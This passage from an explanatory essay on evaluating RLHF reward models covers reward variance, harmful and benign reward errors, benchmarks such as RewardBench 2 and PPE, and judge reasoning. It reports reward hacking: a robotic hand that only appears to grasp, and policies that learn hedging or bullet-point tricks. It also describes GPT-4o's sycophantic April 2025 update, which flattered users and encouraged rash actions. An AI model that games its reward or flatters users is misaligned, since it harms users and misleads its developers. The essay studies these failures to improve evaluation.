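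The experiment also fits the theory only if p is small. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of about 8.0, while log 300,000 is 12.6. If every response were relevant to every prompt, the KL budget would have become the limit at about 1,500 comparisons, and more data would not have raised the peak. For data to remain the limit up to 300,000 comparisons, p has to be below about 0.5%, but Aouad and colleagues did not measure p. They also did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, though their second method imitated it by giving more weight to sampled responses with high learned rewards.

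### One consistent opinion

A gold model gives each answer one fixed score, which removes the disagreement that makes human labels hard to use. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short egg answer and 40% the long one. A gold model fitted to their choices would score the short answer slightly higher. Under Gao and colleagues' labelling rule, the short answer would then win every comparison, and the learner's training data would not show that 40% of people disagree. A policy that always gave the short answer would get the best possible gold reward.

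Sampling labels from the Bradley–Terry model reproduces the 60–40 split, but each label is a separate random draw, so no simulated annotator consistently prefers detail in answers about eggs, rice and pasta. These experiments therefore test how reward models handle random errors around one opinion, not conflicts between groups.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the simulation also leaves out the gap between the labels and what people really want. In practice, a policy can exploit that gap, as the robotic hand did when it only appeared to grasp the object. The simulation has no such gap because the gold model is right by definition. On the riddle about holes and water, the learner chose a description of a pothole from 30,000 answers. The gold model scored it 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the experiment counted the pothole as an improvement.

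Gold models and learners may also share errors. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models are substantially correlated, which may make the simulation unlike real training. Their learners and gold model were all versions of GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues' ten models all started from the same Llama model. If the gold model and the learner both overrate long answers, the gold reward rises as the policy's answers get longer, and the experiment understates overoptimisation. Human judges who didn't share this error could reveal it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, 2025) used human preferences to judge the trained policies.

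An experimenter could restore stable disagreement by using several gold models, one for each group of people, and picking one at random to label each comparison. But scoring the final policy would then require a rule for combining the models' scores, and, as in the Pell Grant example, averaging and majority vote can favour different answers.

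## Why the same reward error can matter or not, depending on the policy

Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy often led to policies of quite different quality. This is partly because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are and how often the policy produces each answer.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

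Suppose a policy writes three answers to the egg question equally often, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which puts them in the correct order. Another scores them 0.2, 0 and 1, so it ranks one of the three pairs wrongly.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each training step changes an answer's logit, the number that the softmax function turns into a probability. The change is the answer's probability times its score minus the average score. One step of size 1 with the accurate reward model raises the best answer's probability from 33.3% to 33.4%, while the same step with the less accurate model raises it to 40.3%.

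Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance:

reward variance = average over the policy's answers of [r(x, y) − average reward]²

The reward variance is 0.00007 for the accurate model and 0.19 for the other. Because this variance is an average over the policy's own answers, it depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

They prove that low variance makes learning slow however accurate the ranking is. The time that training needs to raise the reward by a given amount, whether learned or true, is at least:

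constant × (average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly. The bound doesn't guarantee fast learning when the variance is high.

Multiplying every score by 60 would fix the three-answer example if training used exact gradients. In practice, an algorithm estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the sampling error. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results. Putting reward models on a common scale doesn't always help either. A model might give −1 to gibberish that the policy never produces and 0.50 to 0.52 to everything it does produce, so its scores would cover a wide range overall but hardly differ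 during training.

None of this affects best-of-n sampling, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Different policies, different best reward models

Suppose a short answer and a long answer to a question about eggs are equally good. One reward model gives 1 to the short answer and 0 to everything else, while another gives 1 only to the long answer. If a policy writes the short answer 30% of the time and the long one once in a million times, its reward variance is 0.21 under the first model and 0.000001 under the second. For a policy with those two probabilities swapped, the variances are swapped too. Razin and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that each of two reward models can be far better than the other for some starting policies, even when all the policies start with the same true reward.

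The test of the theory used a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters as the policy and ArmoRM as the gold reward model. Five learned reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy. A sixth model kept the gold model's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. The table shows all six and the gold model, with their scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
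|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. During the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under learned models and could fall.

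After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be perfectly accurate but improve the policy slowly, so the negative values don't mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

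A second experiment used four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward varied with the policy. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance under every policy and rose the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in gold reward.

### How a correct reward can trap a policy

High variance at the start of training doesn't guarantee fast learning even when every score is correct. Shang and colleagues explain why with an equation for each answer's logit. If learning about one answer has no direct effect on the logits of the others, the equation is:

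rate of change of an answer's logit = its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

An answer becomes more probable only if its reward is above the policy's current average, and a common answer gains probability faster than a rare one with the same reward. The table applies the equation to a simplified version of the paper's illustration, in which the average reward starts at 0.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Change in logit |
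|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 |
| Bad | 45% | −1 | −0.45 |

The mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's. As the bad answer disappears, the average reward climbs towards 0.8. The best answer is then rare and only slightly better than average, so progress almost stops.

Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average reward starts at −0.9, and only the best answer is above it. In a numerical solution of the equation, the best answer reaches a probability of 90% after about 13 units of time. With the correct rewards, the best answer has fallen to about 2% by then, and the mediocre answer has risen to 95%. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be made arbitrarily long by making the best answer rare enough at the start.

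The variance starts at 0.82 with the correct rewards and 0.19 with the error, which would have predicted the opposite result. With the correct rewards, however, it falls to 0.09 as the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

From this analysis, Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on the growth of true reward.

| Error | Usual effect | Reason |
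|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training can make the bad answer dominant |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can stall on it |
| A wrong score is below the policy's starting average | Benign, unless the answer is the best one | The answer loses probability anyway |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign | Its low probability keeps its influence small |
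| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Beneficial | The policy avoids stalling on it |

The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients, very small training steps and a linear softmax policy, in which each answer has fixed features and training adjusts only their weights. The proof of the trap also assumes that the features of different answers are unrelated. In a real language model, learning to write one answer changes the probability of similar ones. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, rewarding it may help the policy reach the best one, and an otherwise beneficial error could hinder learning. If their features conflict, the trap is worse.

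The claim about rare answers also weakens as training continues, because the starting probability that the proof allows for a given level of protection shrinks exponentially with training length. Tien and colleagues' robot arm learned to spin at speeds absent from the recordings, so a developer can't assume that errors about rare behaviour will stay harmless.

Shang and colleagues found signs of the trap in a real language model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to satisfy two formatting rules, one of which it already followed much more often than the other. When each rule earned half a point, the policy learned only the easier one. When it earned a point only for satisfying both, it learned both rules in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. For some other pairs of rules, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed, so the reward they recommend depends on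 what the policy can already do.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use these categories to propose harm-aware accuracy, which forgives a wrong ranking if the rejected answer's score is below the policy's average score for that prompt. They estimate this average from ten of the policy's answers. A test example counts as correct when:

highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score)

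To test the measure, they trained four policies on each of 13 public reward models, with three runs per combination and ArmoRM as the gold model. The table gives approximate rank correlations, calculated from their published results, between each measure and the gain in gold reward. It also shows how much of the largest available gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scored highest on each measure.

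| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, accuracy | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama, 1 billion | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy helped with the Llama policies but not with the other two. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of almost 0.3, so most of these values are hard to distinguish from zero. All the correlations are lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for accuracy under PPO. One likely reason is that the 13 models' accuracies on the training prompts were all between 78% and 86%, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. Weighting the test examples by how likely the policy was to write the answers did not consistently help.

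Harm-aware accuracy also misses some harmful errors. If a rejected answer scores below the policy's average and the preferred answer scores lower still, training will suppress both. This does no harm if the preferred answer is mediocre, but the measure counts the ranking as correct even when that answer is excellent and suppressing it does harm.

### Whether random spread helps

If reward variance speeds up learning, a developer might consider adding a random number to each answer's score. A formula in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, shows why this wouldn't work. For a small training step of a standard kind, the change in the average of any property of the answers is roughly the step size times the covariance between that property and the learned reward. Taking the true reward as the property gives:

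gain in true reward ≈ step size × ρ × σ_learned × σ_true

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards, and each σ is a standard deviation over the policy's answers to a prompt. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and σ_learned is 1. Adding independent random scores with a standard deviation of 1 to the learned reward doubles its variance, so σ_learned rises to 1.41, but ρ falls to 0.57. Their product is still 0.8, so the true reward grows no faster. The step also moves the policy about twice as far in KL divergence, because the policy now also favours answers that happened to get high random scores.

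Viswanathan and colleagues argue the same point without the formula, saying that variance between better and worse answers helps, while variance between equally good ones (oversensitivity) does harm. Some training algorithms make this harm worse. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, subtracts the group average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This enlarges small differences, which helps if a reward model gives 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 to answers of different quality. But if the three answers are equally good, it enlarges the meaningless differences just as much.

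The best evidence for their view is the experiment with hedging words, in which a policy trained on raw scores learned to hedge and got worse at following instructions. This eventually happened even when only 10% of the preference pairs rewarded hedging. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well at 10% but was disastrous at 20%, so limiting the spread of scores is not a reliable fix.

The training experiments cover one starting model and one algorithm. They support the distinction between useful and harmful variance, but they don't measure the effect of each separately, because the preferred remedy, grouping similar scores, also removes some differences between better and worse answers.

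### Measurements that expire during training

Wang and colleagues edited a reward model to raise or lower the reward for features such as headings and lists, and used the covariance to predict the effects. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from a partly trained 1.7-billion-parameter policy, scored them with the old and new reward models, and fixed their predictions before training. For the six edits that did not cause runaway changes in answer length, they got the direction right for all 20 changes on which their predictions agreed across six starting policies. The predictions also explained 82% of the edits' overall effect on formatting and length after 200 training steps.

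Predicting quality was harder. Wang and colleagues ranked the six edits by their expected effect on the gap between learned and gold reward. The rank correlation with the actual effects was 0.94 over steps 20 to 30, but over steps 160 to 200 the order had mostly reversed, with a correlation of −0.77. The order of three complete replacements of the reward model did not reverse. In exploratory analyses, the reversal was related to how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A measurement made on one policy can therefore become outdated as the policy changes, so they recommend repeating it during training.

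### What a benchmark score or a failed policy shows

Shang and colleagues' results show that a reward model's score on a single benchmark can be a poor predictor of how much a policy improves in training. A Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and RM-Gemma-2B scored 30.6. Yet the larger Llama policy gained 0.329 in gold reward with RM-Gemma-2B and 0.238 with the Skywork model. A GPT judge preferred the policy trained on RM-Gemma-2B to its starting version 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained on the Skywork model. The Qwen policy gained more with the Skywork model.

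The choice of gold model matters too. For the smaller Llama policy, RM-Gemma-2B produced a larger gain than any Skywork model did when ArmoRM was the gold model, but a smaller gain than any of them when the gold model was from Skywork.

The most extreme case is internlm2, a reward model with 1.8 billion parameters that ranked 82.8% of the test pairs correctly. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest gain for the OLMo policy and the worst result for each of the other three policies. The smaller Llama policy's gold reward fell by 1.9, and the GPT judge chose the trained policy's answers over the starting policy's less than 1% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this difference, since it was 85.4% for OLMo and 85.0% for the smaller Llama.

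The optimisation method can also change how reward models compare. Fang and colleagues tested several reward models using a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. Under best-of-n, a standard Bradley–Terry model, a version trained on majority labels and one that predicts a spread of scores performed similarly. Under PPO, performance with the last two quickly declined.

A failed policy is therefore weak evidence against a reward model until the tester has looked for other causes. The tester can compare the learned reward of the failed policy with that of a better one, as Tien and colleagues did, or try best-of-n sampling from the starting policy. In the three-answer example, the policy gets stuck even though the rewards are correct, but choosing the highest-reward answer from 64 samples would find the best answer 96% of the time.

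## What full training runs reveal about a reward model

Developers build reward models to train policies, so the most natural test is to train a policy with one and ask people to judge the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) supports this approach on the grounds that RLHF aims at a good policy, which often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. But it is hard to tell how much of a policy's success or failure is due to the reward model.

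### Why the result is hard to attribute

Casper and colleagues note that developers usually have no true reward to compare a reward model with, so developers train a policy with the model and judge what the policy produces.

The policy, however, also depends on the training algorithm, the network's design, the amount of computation and many smaller settings. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much these choices can change the evaluation of a reward model, or which of them matter most. Chance also affects the policy, because reinforcement learning is unstable and its results are often hard to reproduce.

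The starting policy also affects the result. Casper and colleagues note that training with a KL penalty resembles Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. If the starting policy writes one answer 100 times less often than another and the penalty strength is 0.1, the rare answer needs a reward 0.46 higher to become equally probable in the best policy.

Human approval is used both to train the reward model and to evaluate the policy, so the same errors can affect both. If annotators wrongly favour long answers, the reward model learns to reward length, the policy writes longer answers, and judges with the same bias approve of them.

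The quality of a trained policy therefore doesn't prove whether the reward model is good or bad. Gleave and colleagues call it a false negative when a good reward produces a bad policy, and a false positive when a bad reward produces a good policy.

A careful experiment can weaken most of these premises, at a price.

| Source of doubt | What a tester can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and settings | Use the same ones for every reward model | They may suit one reward model better than another |
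| Starting policy | Use the same one, then repeat with others | The ranking may differ between policies |
| Chance | Train several policies on each reward model | The cost rises with every run |
| Shared human errors | Use experts, different people or automatic checks | Some errors are common to nearly everyone |

Using the same settings for every reward model makes a comparison repeatable but not necessarily fair. If one reward model's scores are spread ten times as widely as another's, the same KL penalty restrains its policy only a tenth as much. The tester could tune the penalty separately for each reward model, but would then need more runs and a rule for choosing among them.

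Independent judges are easiest to find when answers have a checkable result. For advice or creative writing, a tester might ask specialists, or ask users again after they have acted on the advice. Both options still rely on human judgment, but they make the judges less likely to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

### Noise in the labels and again in the votes

Noise can affect the same experiment twice. Suppose a reward model trained on correct labels would produce a policy that people truly prefer to a rival 56% of the time. Wrong labels weaken the reward model, and the true win rate drops to 53%. The tester then collects votes, a quarter of which go to the wrong answer at random. By the same flip formula that applies to accuracy, the expected share of votes is:

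0.25 + 0.53 × (1 − 2 × 0.25) = 51.5%

The policy's lead over an even split has shrunk from 6 points to 1.5. With 190 votes, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, so even the original 6-point lead would usually go undetected.

Reducing the margin of error to 3 points takes about 1,070 votes, and reducing it to 1.5 points takes about 4,270. Detecting the 53% win rate therefore takes about four times as many votes when random errors affect a quarter of them. Even with these vote counts, the test would miss the lead about half the time.

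Collecting more votes doesn't reduce the effect of chance in training. Suppose the win rate between two policies varies with a standard deviation of 3 points from one pair of training runs to the next. If the tester collects 10,000 votes on a single pair of policies, the votes add an error of only 0.5 points, but the total standard error is 3 points. Spreading the same votes over five pairs of runs reduces the total to 1.4 points.

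### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In September 2024, Frick and colleagues used human votes to compare policies trained with nine reward models. They wanted to know which measurements that don't require a full training run would have predicted the results. Those measurements became a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines 16,038 human preferences with tests of whether reward models prefer correct answers to incorrect ones.

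Every policy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the winner of a training pair. The researchers took the loser from a randomly chosen rank, using the same ranks for every reward model. They then trained one policy on each set of pairs using DPO.

The nine policies and three unmodified Llama models ran for six days on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two unnamed models. About 6,120 people cast 12,190 votes, an average of 190 per pair of models. Frick and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into Arena scores. Each policy appeared in about 2,030 votes, which gives its score a 95% interval of about ±10 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point difference changes an even win rate by about 1.4 percentage points.

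The table compares the Arena scores with each reward model's accuracy at choosing correct answers, averaged over five benchmarks and for mathematics alone.

| Reward model | Accuracy, five benchmarks | Accuracy, mathematics | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 79% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 71% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 73% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 68% | 1200 |
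| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 71% | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 70% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 63% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 70% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 65% | 1172 |

The best policy would beat the starting one in about 55% of votes. Four reward models produced no detectable improvement, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the larger InternLM2-20B. This gap is too large to be noise in the votes, but each reward model trained only one policy, so chance in training could explain part of it.

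### Which measurements predicted the votes

The best predictor of the Arena scores was accuracy on individual human preferences. A reward model's accuracy in ranking 20 well-known language models by overall quality had almost no correlation with those scores. A reward model can rank models well despite misjudging many single answers, because the errors can cancel out. For example, Athene-RM-70B agreed with only 66.6% of individual votes, but its ranking of the 20 models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking.

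On the tests with correct answers, accuracy in mathematics was the most useful single predictor. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results, but this correlation is unreliable because Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, which narrowed the range of scores.

They also found that a reward model's results in its weakest prompt categories predicted the votes better than its average did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. With this approach, the correlation between accuracy and the votes peaked at 0.80, and they report 0.77 for their benchmark overall.

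Nine reward models are too few to estimate such a correlation precisely. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many combinations of measure and prompt category on the same nine models, so the best combination would probably correlate less strongly on new ones. A single model can also change the results substantially. The correlation between the table's average accuracy and the Arena scores is about 0.60, but falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

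Some of the agreement may also arise because Chatbot Arena users provided both the human preferences in the benchmark and the final votes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reward model that agrees with these users helps train a policy they like. It can't show whether their votes reflect preferences, such as a liking for long answers, that they would reconsider on reflection. When Frick and colleagues recalculated the Arena scores with a correction for style, the correlations with human-preference measures fell slightly, while those with correctness measures did not change.

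DPO also tests a reward model less severely than online reinforcement learning does. Each reward model ranked a fixed set of ordinary answers once, before training began. The policy could not generate new answers and learn to favor the ones the reward model overrated, as a policy trained by PPO can.

Only the order of the scores affected the training pairs, so a reward model was not at a disadvantage if its scores were too close together, or too far apart for equally good answers. These conditions favour accuracy as a predictor. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may lead to more overoptimisation or require different qualities in a reward model.

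### How RewardBench 2 avoids disputed labels

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 around answers they could classify as right or wrong, because they considered preferences too subjective. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, and the researchers checked that none appeared in 20 common tests of language models.

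| Domain | Prompts | Basis for the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agreed on which answers were accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | Models voted on the answer and researchers checked each example |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied written criteria and researchers checked the examples |
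| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers responded to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Researchers prepared lists of right and wrong answers |

Outside the Ties subset, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. This is harder than judging a pair. A reward model with an independent 84% chance of ranking the right answer above each wrong one would pass only 0.84³, or about 59%, of the prompts.

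RewardBench 2's labels should be less noisy than ordinary preferences, but the benchmark leaves out much of what people disagree about. For example, Malik and colleagues removed safety categories where users might reasonably want different behaviour. A reward model could therefore score well on the benchmark while handling matters of taste badly.

### Good guidance for best-of-n and weaker guidance for PPO

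To see whether the benchmark predicts practical results, Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores correlated with average results at 0.87. The researchers generated the answers with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model built on Llama 3.1, because stronger models gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made less difference.

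They then trained the same Tulu model by PPO with 17 reward models. The table groups the reward models by the language model they were built from and the preference data they were trained on. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, data included Tulu preferences | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
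| Built from Tulu, labels deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, only Skywork preferences | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the tests in the PPO column. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, and training with one of them reduced this average to 38.0. But among the nine reward models in the top row, a difference of 19 benchmark points had almost no effect on the policy. The reward model used to train the best policy scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

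The reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet they barely improved the policy under PPO. A weaker KL penalty did not solve the problem. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from a model in their own policy's family, rather than simply use that reward model.

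"Family" has a narrow meaning here. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share the same original language model and differ in their later training. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own family, but this doesn't explain why a mismatch would hurt PPO so much. The mismatched reward models' scores may have had low variance on Tulu's answers, which would slow PPO without affecting best-of-n.

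Other evidence suggests that matching the reward model's family to the policy's isn't a reliable rule. In the experiments by Shang and colleagues, a Llama policy gained more from a reward model built on Gemma than from the Llama-based Skywork model at the top of RewardBench 2. Among the policies that Frick and colleagues trained with DPO, a Llama model that learned from InternLM2-7B also did well.

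The PPO results may also understate the danger of overoptimisation, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy) across a variety of settings. If a policy improved and then collapsed, they would record its peak. This is a sensible way to measure what a reward model can achieve, but a developer who can't recognise the peak might release a worse version.

Like RewardBench 2, the other benchmarks tested, including PPE, predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly. Across the 17 reward models, their scores correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 to 0.97.

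### Two judges with similar scores

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a clearer case of a benchmark failing to predict training results in *R-Align*. They compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. They used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same setup.

The learned reward rose steadily in both runs and gave no sign that one of them was failing. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy kept improving on tests of science, programming, instruction following and general conversation, but with RRM-32B its average score on the same tests collapsed.

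The judges' accuracy had not revealed the problem, so Lai and colleagues looked for a difference in the reasons behind correct verdicts. In their example, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy in a bulleted list, and the other offers a clinical explanation of anxiety. A judge that prefers the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points has reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. A policy trained with that judge could earn more reward by adding bullet points to cold answers.

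The table shows each judge's accuracy on three sets of comparisons and the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons.

| Test | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

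Lai and colleagues then trained new judges. When they rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose to 75.5%, but the share of unsound reasons rose to 46.9%. When they also required a sound reason, accuracy was 76.3% and the share fell to 29.2%.

The policy's average test score rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with the original judge, 59.4 with the judge rewarded only for its verdicts, and 61.7 with the judge that also had to give sound reasons. Most of the improvement was in general conversation, and mathematics scores did not rise.

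One proposal is to replace accuracy with the share of a judge's verdicts that are both correct and well reasoned. Across the judges used for training, this stricter measure correlated with the policy's average score at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B, the one judge that led to collapse. For the other six judges, the published results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Excluding RRM-32B makes accuracy a much better predictor. Checking the reasons still appears to help, but with only six judges, the difference between the measures could be due to chance.

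The check on reasons relies on another judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the other models' reasons matched them. A sound explanation that differs from Gemini's might therefore count as unsound. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem in practice, because other advanced models rarely failed the check. A judge's written reason also may not be what led it to its verdict. Finally, Qwen3-14B's success could be partly due to its belonging to the same model family as the policy.

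### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Deployment exposes a policy to far more people than an experiment can. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

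OpenAI admits that it did not catch the problem before launch, in a passage quoted by lennxa, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Its checks before release did not stop the update, which it withdrew within days. The company raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, harms that a single answer may not reveal.

In a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says that its training uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It says that this update put too much weight on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

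A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it. Suppose a user describes a plan to quit a job without savings, and the chatbot calls the plan brave. The user may sincerely like this answer and later be worse off for following it. A reward model could predict such ratings with ideal accuracy and calibration and still train the policy to encourage bad decisions.

Casper and colleagues describe this same overlap between training and testing. If a developer trains a model on immediate approval and judges the new version the same way, a more flattering version may look like an improvement. To notice the harm, the developer needs other evidence, such as sycophancy tests, reviews of long conversations or later reports from users.

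Different users may also need different behaviour. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that a single default can't suit all of them. Warm encouragement may help someone who lacks confidence but harm someone about to act rashly.

The episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. That would require training the same update with and without them, preferably several times. It also can't show how often training on user ratings leads to sycophancy, because developers rarely publish explanations of updates that cause no trouble. And it doesn't establish that a reward model made inaccurate predictions, since the ratings may have favoured the behaviour that OpenAI later withdrew.
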